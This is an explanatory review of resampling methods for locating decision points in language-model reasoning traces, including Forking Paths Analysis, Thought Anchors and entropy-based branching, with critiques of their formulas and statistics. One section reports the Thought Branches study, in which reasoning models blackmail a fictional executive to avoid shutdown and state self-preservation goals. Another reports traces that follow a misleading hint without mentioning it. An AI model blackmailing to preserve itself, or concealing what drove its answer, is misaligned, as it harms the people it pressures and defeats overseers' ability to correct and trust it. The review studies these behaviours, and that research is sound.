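The analysis starts from a single response, the base path, which the model usually writes by choosing the most likely token at every position. The researchers record the probabilities of the leading candidates at each position. They append each candidate with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten per position, to the unchanged text before that position, and let the model write 30 continuations for each. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then extracts the final answer from each continuation.

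The answers reached after token w at position t form the outcome distribution o_{t,w}. Averaging over the candidate tokens, with their probabilities as weights, gives the outcome distribution at the position:

o_t = Σ_w p(w) o_{t,w}

A graph of o_t by position shows how probable each answer was just before the model generated each token of the base path.

To find sudden changes automatically, Bigelow and colleagues reduce each distribution to one number, its straight-line (L2) distance from the starting distribution. A Bayesian change-point model divides the resulting curve into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates the probability of a break at every position. A response counts as having a change point if the probability of at least one break is above 90%.

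Measuring only the distance from the starting distribution can hide a change. If the answers 12 and 15 start at even odds, a 90/10 split and a 10/90 split are equally far from the start, so a reversal from one to the other wouldn't register. The model used to detect breaks also produced false positives, finding breaks in tiny fluctuations on curves that hardly moved. The researchers had to tune its noise setting by hand and add random noise to the curves.

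The averaging limits how far the outcome distribution can jump at one token. Let the base path's token have probability p and lead to the distribution o*, and let r be the average distribution after the alternatives. Then o_t = p o* + (1 − p) r, and the change when the model commits to the token is

o* − o_t = (1 − p)(o* − r)

A token with probability p can change any answer's probability by at most 1 − p. A token with probability 0.99 can therefore shift it by at most one percentage point, and a shift of 50 points requires a token with probability 0.5 or less.

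Bigelow and colleagues asked whether forks are just improbable tokens that divert the model's reasoning. They found only a very slight positive correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point there, and many of the clearest change points fell on high-probability tokens. The test couldn't include very unlikely choices, because every token on a greedy base path is the most likely one at its position. The limit above also means that a large jump can't originate at a nearly certain token. Some of the change points found at high-probability tokens may therefore belong to a neighbouring token, or come from noise in the samples or from the candidates below 5% that the method leaves out.

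### What the method found in GPT-3.5

The 2024 experiments used GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct), which has no built-in reasoning mode and wrote short chains of thought because it was prompted to, so the results don't describe current reasoning models. Each base path used about a million tokens and cost about $2, so the researchers limited themselves to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. HotpotQA seems to be an exception. The researchers describe using about 18 questions from each of three difficulty levels, and the reported 32% matches 17 of 53 but no whole number out of 30.

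| Task | What the model had to do | Responses with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| GSM8k | Solve math word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts to answer a question | 32% | 0.26 |
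| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions from many fields | 43% | 0.13 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |

In CoinFlip, the outcome distribution was mostly static from the first token. In LastLetter, it often stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer itself. The resulting change point is real, but it marks the answer rather than a step that led to it. AQuA and MMLU also had many change points near the end of the response, so the percentages overstate how often an intermediate step decided the outcome.

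One HotpotQA question depends on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At the start of the response, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome at roughly 40%, and it remained so until token 34. At that token the model named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and nearly every continuation from there ended with her name. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at this position produced a completely different distribution of final answers. The model later placed Sara in a film she wasn't in, but the outcome had already shifted to her before that error. If measured only at the end, the model's confidence would have been close to 100%.

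Names and numbers are obvious places for a fork. On a physics question from MMLU, the model wrote out a calculation whose result is 8.9, the correct option, but then answered 9.8. The digit 9 had a probability of 54% and the digit 8 had 29%. Counting all other tokens as one gives a token entropy of at least 0.99 nats, so this decision point was also a high-entropy token by Wang and colleagues' threshold.

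Other forks were harder to foresee. In a GSM8k problem about electricity use, the words "weekly consumption" could continue with an opening parenthesis or with "by". Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2025) report in the conference version of *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* that the most probable answer was $3,528 after the parenthesis and $504 after "by". Both are wrong. The correct answer, 21, had been the most probable at the start but disappeared partway through. The parenthesis only opens an optional remark, such as a unit, but $3,528 is seven times $504, so the wording may have affected whether the model multiplied by the days of the week.

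Bigelow and colleagues suggest that forks at such innocuous tokens mean the model's answer is determined as each token is sampled, not planned in advance. The example fits that reading, but the researchers picked their illustrations for being interesting and don't report what share of all forks fall on punctuation.

### The survival formula

An alternative token can lead somewhere very different even if the base path never takes it. Bigelow and colleagues count these cases with a survival analysis. The hazard h(t) is the total probability, at position t, of tokens whose outcome distribution differs from that of the base path's token by more than a threshold. The survival rate should be the probability of drawing none of them up to a given position. The 2024 preprint gives it as

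S(t) = 1 − Π h(t′)

where the product runs over the positions up to t. The correct formula is

S(t) = Π (1 − h(t′))

With a hazard of 0.1 at each of three positions, the correct formula gives survival rates of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The printed formula gives 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, so survival wrongly increases with each hazard. The conference version repeats the error. But the published survival curves fall along the response and end below 0.3 in the three examples shown, so the researchers presumably used the correct formula.

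The survival rates in the table use a distance threshold of 0.6, which for two possible answers means a shift of more than 42 percentage points. CoinFlip can have no change points and still have a mean survival rate of only 0.20 because small hazards compound. Thirty positions with a hazard of 5% each give a survival rate of 0.95³⁰, or 0.21, even though the outcome distribution at each position needs to give only about 2% to other answers. This calculation assumes that the model stays on the base path after every harmless draw and so is exposed to all thirty hazards, but a freshly sampled response soon leaves that path. A survival rate of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of new responses would give a different answer.

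### How much of the token entropy concerns the answer

Data of this kind can also be used to estimate the information that a token carries about the answer. H(o_t) is the answer entropy before the token, and H(o_{t,w}) is the answer entropy after token w. The information is the difference between the first and the weighted average of the second:

I(X; A | c) = H(o_t) − Σ_w p(w) H(o_{t,w})

Suppose a position has two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. After the more likely token, the answers 12 and 15 have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After the other token, they have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8.

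1. Before the token, the answer 12 has probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the answer entropy is 0.664 nats.
2. The answer entropy is 0.325 nats after the likelier token and 0.500 after the other. The weighted average is 0.395.
3. The token carries 0.664 − 0.395 = 0.269 nats of information about the answer.

The token's entropy is 0.673 nats, which is the most information the token could carry about the answer, and it actually carries 40% of that. The other 0.404 nats of entropy would remain even if the answer were known, because each possible token can lead to either answer.

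The estimate should use unweighted counts of the answers, but Bigelow and colleagues state that they weight each sampled continuation by its probability. This counts the probability twice, because likely continuations already appear more often in a random sample. A continuation with a log-probability 5 nats higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight, so a handful of the 30 samples could determine the whole distribution.

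Small samples create a further problem, because random differences between the branches look like information. If all candidate tokens lead to the same distribution over K answers and each gets S continuations, the estimate is too high on average by roughly

(K − 1)(1 − Σ_w p(w)²) / (2S)

For four equally likely synonyms, two possible answers and 30 continuations, this comes to 0.0125 nats, although the true value is zero. Over 2,000 such positions, it adds up to 25 nats, more than three times the 6.91-nat maximum for an AIME answer.

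Weak decision points are therefore hard to find. In the earlier example, two equally likely tokens led to an answer 80% and 60% of the time, and the choice between them gave only 0.024 nats of information about the answer. With 30 continuations per token, the estimated information would exceed 0.032 nats about 5% of the time even if the choice had no effect. Detecting the difference between 80% and 60% with a probability of 80% takes roughly 82 continuations per token at a single position chosen in advance. A search through thousands of positions needs many more, since a 5% error rate over 2,000 positions gives 100 false alarms.

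The method also cannot find rare errors. A wrong digit with a probability of 0.1% falls below the 5% cutoff, so the method never samples a continuation from it, even if the digit would change the answer.

### Smooth curves with a few jumps

The graphs for GPT-3.5 are jagged, and Bigelow and colleagues called the model's uncertainty "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers suggest. Sampling alone causes some of the jaggedness. If an answer has a true probability of 0.5 and one token is nearly certain, an estimate from 30 continuations has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Estimates at two neighbouring positions will then typically differ by about 13 points even if the true probability is the same at both.

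Bigelow, Zur and colleagues measured this noise in *Forking Fast* (August 2026). They generated 1.77 billion tokens with two open 8-billion-parameter models on tinyMMLU, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions that stands in for the full MMLU benchmark. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at every sentence because its reasoning is much longer. They collected 200 continuations for each candidate token, or 1,000 for two of the questions.

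They compared outcome distributions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answers' probabilities. With two answers, it equals the change in either one's probability. They split the 1,000 continuations into separate groups of equal size, estimated the outcome distribution from each, and measured the distance between the estimates. In theory, for independent samples, this distance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so four times as many continuations halve the noise. This corresponds to a slope of −0.5 on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the measured slope was −0.490. Over the whole dataset, the main text reports slopes of −0.476 for Llama and −0.484 for DeepSeek. The appendix reports −0.477 and −0.458, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

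With hundreds of continuations, the noise was small, and the outcome distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply at a few points, sometimes within a single token. This is the evidence that the underlying curve is smooth apart from those points. The square-root law alone doesn't show this, because continuations from a fixed prefix are independent, and the noise would shrink at the same rate if the true outcome distribution jumped at every token. Most questions seem to have no sharp changes. The analysis of jumps larger than 0.15 covers 35 questions, and that of jumps larger than 0.20 covers 21.

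Much of the rapid fluctuation in a graph based on 30 continuations is probably noise, so it isn't evidence that the model's answer depends on every word. But a collapse like the one at "Mia" is far too large to be noise. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues found about the same number of change points with 10 to 20 continuations as with 30, but they drew the smaller samples from the same 30 continuations, so both counts could include the same false positives. Nobody has repeated the GPT-3.5 measurements with larger samples, so we don't know what share of its change points would still appear.

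Bigelow, Zur and colleagues use the smoothness to save computation. Their program looks for change points, divides the response there, and pools the answer counts of neighbouring positions within each segment. With five continuations at every fourth token, the smoothed estimate for Llama was as accurate as a raw estimate from five times as many continuations. With 30 continuations, it matched a raw estimate from 3.3 times as many, and with 100, smoothing no longer helped. The gains for DeepSeek were similar.

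Smoothing helps least near large jumps, which are what a search for decision points is trying to find. It still improved on the raw counts around jumps of at least 0.10, but the advantage was gone at a threshold of 0.15, and at 0.20 smoothing was marginally worse. Resampling at fewer positions also misses forks. With 30 continuations, the error near forks rose from 0.067 when resampling at every fourth token to 0.159 at every sixteenth, where the estimate essentially skipped the jump. For large jumps, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's discussion that the method is about four times as efficient without losing accuracy at forks.

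The study covers two small models and one kind of question, with five possible outcomes (the four options and "other"). It capped continuations at 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. In one DeepSeek example, the fork is the point where continuations stop reaching an answer, which may have more to do with the length limit than with a change in which answer the model favors. The program's 90% credible intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it, so the researchers recommend using only its point estimates. They also state that an autonomous AI agent, Silico, carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. It is still unknown whether long traces on open-ended problems are equally smooth.

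### Resampling whole sentences

Resampling at every token of a reasoning trace several thousand tokens long takes a lot of compute, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled at each sentence instead in *Thought Anchors*. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and chose ten that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each of the ten, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and they generated 100 continuations at each sentence.

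Researchers can measure a sentence's effect by comparing the model's answers with and without it. They cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue from there repeatedly. The model often writes much the same sentence again, which doesn't help measure the original's effect, so they keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning, as judged by a separate text-comparison model. The sentence's counterfactual importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the answers in these continuations and the answers when the original sentence is kept.

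Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those where the model backtracks, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recall facts or calculate. This also held for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations appeared to matter most, because forced answers also reflect progress in the calculation.

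One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence doesn't reveal the rise, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

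Counterfactual importance differs from the information a sentence carries because it ignores how likely the alternative was. In the worked example, the answers 12 and 15 have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 after the original sentence, and 0.2 and 0.8 after a different one. The importance of the original sentence is 1.363 nats whether the model writes it 60% or 95% of the time, but the information falls from 0.269 nats at 60% to 0.062 nats at 95%. A sentence can therefore have high counterfactual importance even when the model had little uncertainty about writing it, and token entropy would then give little sign of that importance.

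In these traces, resampling tended to change the meaning of planning and doubt sentences more often than that of calculations, and those categories also had more effect on the answer. This gives some support for looking for decisions where the model is uncertain. However, the evidence comes from category averages on ten problems, which the researchers selected because the outcome was in doubt. They also warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations begin with a different meaning, as happens with sentences that the model nearly always repeats.

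Some sentences mainly influence what the model writes next. In a problem about page numbers, the model obtained 89 and wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." "Wait" is a typical high-entropy word, and this sentence raised by 32 percentage points the probability that the model would announce a step-by-step recheck. The trace still ended with a wrong answer.

Bogdan and colleagues also kept the model from drawing on one sentence at a time, by blocking its attention to that sentence, and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. The results agreed with resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention captures only direct effects, while resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between, so the two methods shouldn't be expected to match perfectly.

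### Ideas that return and influences that accumulate

Removing a sentence may have no effect because the model expresses the same idea a little later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this in *Thought Branches* (ICLR 2026). In their test, an AI system at a fictional company finds emails revealing that the executive responsible for its planned shutdown is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

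Whenever a removed idea came back, they resampled again from that point and counted the rounds needed to remove it. They then calculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher. Without the correction for returning ideas, all categories looked about equally important.

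The method itself partly produces the result for plans. A continuation that never again mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever caused the model to drop the plan. Selecting such continuations therefore produces a large difference even if the removed sentence had little effect. The result for self-preservation is less open to this objection, because the outcome barely changed even when the idea never reappeared. But that result concerns only what the models wrote, and Macar and colleagues note that it doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role internally.

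The researchers also compared ways of replacing text. In the blackmail test, sentences that they wrote themselves or took from other traces mostly had effects near zero. When they instead resampled the model at that position and selected sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, those sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The models continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there for 25% of the handwritten sentences and 11% of the resampled ones. On MATH problems the order was reversed, at 9% and 32%. At least in tests like the blackmail scenario, inserting text the model would hardly have written can make a real decision point look unimportant. Forking Paths Analysis avoids this with its 5% threshold.

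A fixed resampling budget can also be spread over many traces. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants, generated 500 traces for each version of a resume, and continued each trace only once from every sentence. They then averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. The largest effect they list is a 7.5 percentage point rise in the probability of an interview, after "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." Near even odds, this shift corresponds to only about 0.01 nats. Although 99% of traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection, the sentence itself had almost no effect because the text before it had already led to that answer.

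Many small effects can still add up to a different answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of responses giving the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the trace, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this while keeping more and more of the trace.

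The model gave the suggested answer more often as more of the trace was kept. The increase was usually gradual rather than concentrated at one sentence, so in most of these traces no single decision point accounts for the wrong answer. The hint also made the model reconsider less often, since the token "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted traces.

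## High-entropy tokens that change only the wording

Resampling at every high-entropy token in a long trace would take a lot of compute, so some researchers have sorted these tokens by their role in the text, and others have tested only a few positions per response. The number of tokens they count as decisions depends heavily on how they define a decision.

### Planning phrases in the top 30%

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, compared high-entropy tokens with what they call planning tokens, which are the tokens in phrases that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach". All other tokens, including those in calculations and formatting, count as execution tokens.

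They built the list of planning phrases automatically:

1. They collected phrases of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions and used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to group phrases with similar meanings.
2. For each group, they counted how many solutions contain at least one of its phrases.
3. They kept the 20% of groups that occur in the most solutions. Any token inside one of these phrases is a planning token.

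Wang, Xu and colleagues marked the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. This group included more than half of the planning tokens, but fewer than 10% of the tokens in it were planning tokens. They conclude that high entropy alone is a poor sign that a token has a strategic function, and that many high-entropy tokens may only vary the phrasing or the calculation.

Part of this asymmetry is arithmetic. If planning tokens make up a share s of all tokens, and a share r of them has high entropy, then the share of high-entropy tokens that plan is

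q = r s / 0.30

Fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens (the top 30%) were planning tokens, and more than half of planning tokens had high entropy, so planning tokens must make up less than 6% of all tokens. Even if every planning token had high entropy, they would fill at most a fifth of the top 30%. Most high-entropy tokens therefore had to be something else, however closely planning and entropy are related. The share of planning tokens with high entropy is more informative, because it would be 30% if planning and entropy were unrelated, and it was more than half. A high-entropy token is therefore at least about 1.7 times as likely as an average token to belong to a planning phrase.

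A stricter entropy threshold could raise or lower the share of selected tokens that are planning tokens. If planning tokens are 5% of the text and half of them are among the top 10% of tokens by entropy, they make up 25% of that top group. If only a tenth of them are, they make up 5%. Wang, Xu and colleagues used only the 30% threshold, so their result doesn't show whether planning tokens are more common among the tokens with the very highest entropy.

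The method describes planning phrases as three to five words long, but the published list includes single words such as "but", "so", "thus" and "therefore". A choice between "so" and "thus" would count as planning, even though it usually changes only the wording. The list also leaves out the content of most plans. In one sample trace, the model writes "Maybe I can set k=b+c". The words "maybe I can" are on the list, but the substitution, the actual idea, counts as execution. Because the list is made of phrases that occur in many solutions, it favors phrases that fit any problem, and the name of a rarely used theorem would not be on it.

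The planning label also depends on which token the model drew, but entropy doesn't. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "Wait" or to keep calculating. The position counts as planning only if the model draws "Wait", so the comparison misses places where the model could have changed course but didn't.

These problems probably don't overturn the main result. For more than half of the high-entropy tokens to be planning tokens, the list would have to miss over four-fifths of those planning tokens. That is conceivable if planning includes every choice of formula or substitution, but unlikely if it means announcing a new approach. When Wang, Xu and colleagues deleted 30% of the list's phrases at random, their training curves barely changed. But they didn't repeat the comparison with high-entropy tokens, and deleting phrases doesn't test the effect of adding missing ones.

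The comparison shows that most high-entropy tokens lie outside common planning phrases, but it involved no resampling, so it doesn't establish that these tokens affect only the wording. A token outside those phrases can still change the answer, as a wrong digit does.

The researchers also trained models with extra weight on planning tokens. These tokens get 1.2 times the usual advantage in a correct response and 0.8 times the usual penalty in a wrong one, so training favors the listed phrases whether or not they helped. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 73.1%, up from 68.5% with ordinary GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the changes on six benchmarks ranged from −1.4 to +2.1 points. Rewarding high entropy at every position worked less well. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 57.4% on MATH500, against 77.6% with ordinary GRPO, though it did slightly better on AMC. Its responses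 also grew longer without a consistent gain in accuracy, which fits the view that much token entropy has little to do with solving the problem. The researchers didn't test training on high-entropy tokens alone, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of token is the better target.

### Replacing a token and checking the answer

*Reasoning Pattern Matters* tests whether replacing high-entropy tokens changes the final answer. The task is a yes-or-no question: do two numbers in a Chinese company's financial documents refer to the same fact? Differently trained versions of Qwen3-8B first wrote a response by choosing the most likely token at each step. The researchers then replaced the token at each of the five highest-entropy positions with its three most likely alternatives. They generated ten continuations for each replacement, or 150 per response. A position counts as a decision point if,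 for at least one replacement, more than half of the continuations end in a different answer from the original.

The test is meant to exclude near-synonyms such as "company" and "company's". In another response, the model had to choose between "2024" and "2023" as the date of one of the numbers, and later between "different" and "consistent" as its verdict. The date is a reasoning step that can determine the answer, but the verdict is nearly the answer itself, so we learn little about what led to it by replacing that word.

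The words that passed the test depended on how the model had learned the task. After training on human-written reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, these words included "different", "not" and "annual". After reinforcement learning alone, words such as "but", "because" and "if" were prominent. Connecting words are therefore not always a matter of style, since for some models replacing one can coincide with a different answer.

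However, the test has no baseline, because it never samples continuations from the original token. It only compares the continuations after a replacement with the single original answer. Suppose the model gives the original answer 60% of the time whichever token it writes. Each replacement then has a 17% chance of producing at least six continuations out of ten whose answer differs from the original. With three replacements, the position has a 42% chance of passing, even though the token makes no difference. Forking Paths Analysis reduces this problem by sampling continuations from the original token as well.

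The study demonstrates a way to separate decisions from wording. It reports which words passed but not what share of the high-entropy positions failed, so it doesn't show how common each is.

### Why one method finds digits and operators

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different list of forks. Its method saves computation when a model answers the same question many times and takes a majority vote. The model first writes up to 2,048 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The program finds the position where the model's confidence was lowest, and the model writes 32 continuations from just before that position. On AIME problems, the ten most common tokens at these positions included "a", "b", "=", "+" and several digits, but no connecting words.

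Al-Khalili and colleagues suggest that such symbols are important because a sign or an operator can determine the rest of a calculation. That can certainly happen, as in the physics question where GPT-3.5 wrote 9.8 instead of 8.9. But the way the program selects positions offers a simpler explanation for the list. The paper defines confidence as the average log-probability of the ten most likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1:

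c = (1/10) Σ_j ln p_j

The program then picks the position where c is lowest. But c is highest, at −ln 10 or −2.30, when all ten tokens are equally likely, and it falls to −8.29 when one token has probability 0.9991 and the other nine have 0.0001 each. As printed, the rule therefore tends to select positions where the model is nearly certain. It would need a minus sign in front of the average to find uncertain ones.

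The results suggest that the experiments used the formula as printed, though the missing sign could be a misprint. Besides the lowest-c rule, Al-Khalili and colleagues tried choosing the position with the highest c and the position with the highest entropy. If the sign were missing only in print, the lowest-c and entropy rules would select mostly the same positions and should use similar numbers of tokens. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the lowest-c rule used 16.0 million tokens, the highest-c rule 20.8 million and the entropy rule 21.5 million. In five of the six combinations of model and AIME year, the entropy rule's token count was closer to that of the highest-c rule than to that of the lowest-c rule. This evidence is indirect, and checking the program's code would settle the question.

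If the rule does select nearly certain positions, those positions should contain digits and operators. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, parts of formulas were among the tokens with the lowest average entropy. The list also counts how often each token appears among the selected positions, which favors symbols that are common in mathematics anyway. Al-Khalili and colleagues found that 83% of the positions they examined on AIME 2024 were inside or just after a key reasoning step, but they give no corresponding figure for random positions.

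The method doesn't need real decision points to work. It never forces the model to choose a different token, so at a nearly certain position most continuations start with the same digit and diverge later. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2024, majority voting was 86.0% accurate whether the program chose positions with the lowest c, the highest c or the highest entropy. The method used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than starting every response from the beginning, usually with similar accuracy. These results support reusing the start of a response, but they aren't evidence that answers diverge at digits and operators.

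### Clusters of high-entropy tokens

Even a correct ranking by entropy has a practical drawback, because the highest-ranking tokens tend to lie close together. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* measured this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on AIME 2026. The model wrote one response to each problem, then four new continuations from each of four selected positions in that response. When the positions were the four tokens with the highest entropy, 23.6% of the pairs of positions were within 5% of the response's length of each other, compared with 8.9% for random positions.

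Branching at two neighbouring positions wastes computation because their prefixes are almost identical. Unless a decision point lies between them, the continuations have nearly the same distribution of answers. The table shows how often at least one of the 17 responses was correct.

| Where the continuations start | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Random positions | 10.0% |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 12.0% |
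| Equally spaced positions | 13.3% |
| High-entropy tokens at least 5% of the response apart | 14.0% |
| Early steps that later tokens attend to most | 14.7% |
| High-entropy tokens at least 10% of the response apart | 15.3% |
| Starts of the sentences with the highest average entropy | 17.3% |

Spacing the positions equally, regardless of entropy, worked slightly better than choosing the highest-entropy tokens. Yet continuations from the highest-entropy tokens varied the most by an embedding-based measure, with an average distance of 0.107, compared with 0.080 for random positions. More variety by this measure doesn't necessarily mean more routes to the correct answer.

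Sentence entropy's lead over the spaced tokens could easily be chance, though the researchers take it as a sign that sentence entropy finds more meaningful decision points. AIME has 30 problems a year, so five repetitions make 150 attempts, and the rates of 15.3% and 17.3% correspond to 23 and 26 successes. Even the gap between 12.0% and 17.3% is only eight successes, and the researchers report no error bars.

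The sentence method also moves the branch to the start of the sentence, so the model can replace the whole sentence. Branching at a high-entropy token mid-sentence keeps everything before that token. To separate the effect of branch position from that of the selection method, researchers could select sentences by their single highest-entropy token and branch at the start of those sentences.

The study then used the same selection rules in training. On MATH500, average accuracy was 63.5% with sentence entropy, 61.3% with token entropy and 61.5% with random positions. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, but the differences are small.

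### What averaging over a sentence or window can fix

Averaging entropy over a sentence reduces the influence of isolated spikes. A choice between two spellings or two brackets may have high entropy, but if the surrounding tokens are predictable, the sentence's average stays low. Each sentence also appears only once in the ranking, however many high-entropy tokens it contains, which prevents some of the clustering. Window rules work similarly. The five-token filter of Jiang and colleagues, for example, removes a lone synonym choice.

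But averaging can't separate a choice of meaning from a choice of wording. Let S be the model's next sentence, M its meaning and c the prefix. The sentence determines its meaning, so the chain rule gives

H(S | c) = H(M | c) + H(S | M, c)

The last term is the uncertainty about how to express a given meaning. The sum of the token entropies along a sentence, averaged over the sentences the model might write, equals the total on the left. This sum doesn't show how much of the total belongs to each term on the right.

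For example, suppose a model can express one idea in 16 equally likely sentences. At another point, it can express either of two equally likely ideas, each in eight equally likely sentences. The total entropy is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, at both points, and if every sentence has 20 tokens, the average is 0.139 nats per token. But only the second point has any uncertainty about which idea comes next, which accounts for 0.69 of its 2.77 nats.

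Sentence length distorts the ranking further. Suppose a 40-token sentence has only one uncertain token, a 60/40 choice that settles the answer. Its average entropy is 0.017 nats. A four-token sentence whose only uncertain token is a choice among four equally likely synonyms has an average of 0.347 nats, about 20 times as high. Adding the entropies instead of averaging avoids this dilution but favors long sentences, which have more room for variations in wording.

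To measure uncertainty about meaning, researchers would have to sample many versions of the next sentence and group those with the same meaning. This removes the uncertainty due to synonyms, but not the uncertainty due to every choice that leaves the answer unchanged, such as the choice between two methods that give the same result. Grouping by meaning could also hide a real decision point, like the harmless-looking parenthesis in the GPT-3.5 example.

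### Forks in diffusion language models

Some evidence that uncertain positions contain real decisions comes from diffusion language models. These models start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. A common strategy first fills in the positions where the model is most confident. Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, argue that this order can settle important choices before the model reaches them.

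They define a fork token as a position whose value sharply limits which outcomes remain possible. In their example, a program can import either of two libraries, numpy or statistics. The model is uncertain at the import line but overconfident about the later lines that use the library. Suppose it gives the two libraries equal probability at the import line, but 95% and 5% at a later line. The choice of library has an entropy of 0.693 nats if the model fills in the import first. Filling in the later line first fixes the import and lowers the entropy to 0.199 nats, so most samples use the same library.

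To avoid this, Olausson and colleagues fill in positions in a partly random order, where positions the model is more confident about are still more likely to come first. They tested the method with two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B-Instruct, on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks, and measured how often at least one of many samples solved a problem. Filling in the most confident positions first did worse than writing from left to right on all four benchmarks with both models. The partly random order nearly matched left-to-right writing in every case except Dream on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

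Variation in wording alone can't explain this gain, because it wouldn't make any sample more likely to be correct. Some choices that the confident-first order suppresses must affect the outcome. But the method changes the order throughout the text, so the gain doesn't show which positions were responsible. More randomness isn't always better. A completely random order caught up on the mathematics benchmarks but did much worse on the programming ones.

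A more direct test reportedly found that 44% of the tested fork positions on GSM8K and 79% on MATH led to two or more distinct outcomes. These percentages cover only fork positions, so decisions could still be a small share of all high-entropy tokens. Reaching two outcomes also doesn't show that the token changes their probabilities, since an undecided model can reach both answers whichever token it writes. The percentages can't be applied directly to ordinary reasoning traces, because entropy in a diffusion model can depend on later text that the model has already filled in, while a model that writes from left to right has only the earlier text.

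## How uncertainty about the answer changes over the steps

Most token entropy has little to do with the answer, so some researchers instead measure the model's uncertainty about the answer as the trace grows. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) did this for three open reasoning models in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They conclude that the uncertainty stays high for a while and then drops sharply, and they use the drop as a signal to stop the model early.

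### Forcing an answer every 128 tokens

Xu and colleagues interrupted each reasoning trace every 128 tokens, appended a prompt such as "The answer is", and let the model write an answer. They measured uncertainty at that step by averaging the token entropy over the answer. The trace then continued as if uninterrupted. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3-14B on 100 random problems from Bespoke-Stratos-17k, which covers mathematics, coding, science and logic.

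Xu and colleagues' readings are related to answer entropy but not equal to it. Like Guo's measure, they average token entropy over the positions of one answer, so their values depend on which answer is used. Xu and colleagues use the answer the model writes instead of appending the correct one as Guo did, so their method also works when the correct answer is unknown.

### A high plateau, a drop and a low plateau

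In the first phase, which Xu and colleagues call the Uncertainty Region, entropy was high and fewer than 20% of the forced answers were correct. According to their conference slides, the model gave five or more different answers during this phase. Then entropy fell abruptly and stayed low. In this second phase, the Confidence Region, accuracy rose above 60%. The models often wrote more than 30% of the trace after finding the correct answer.

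The drop came later on hard problems. The table gives its average position as a share of the trace.

| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.9% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0% | 52.0% |

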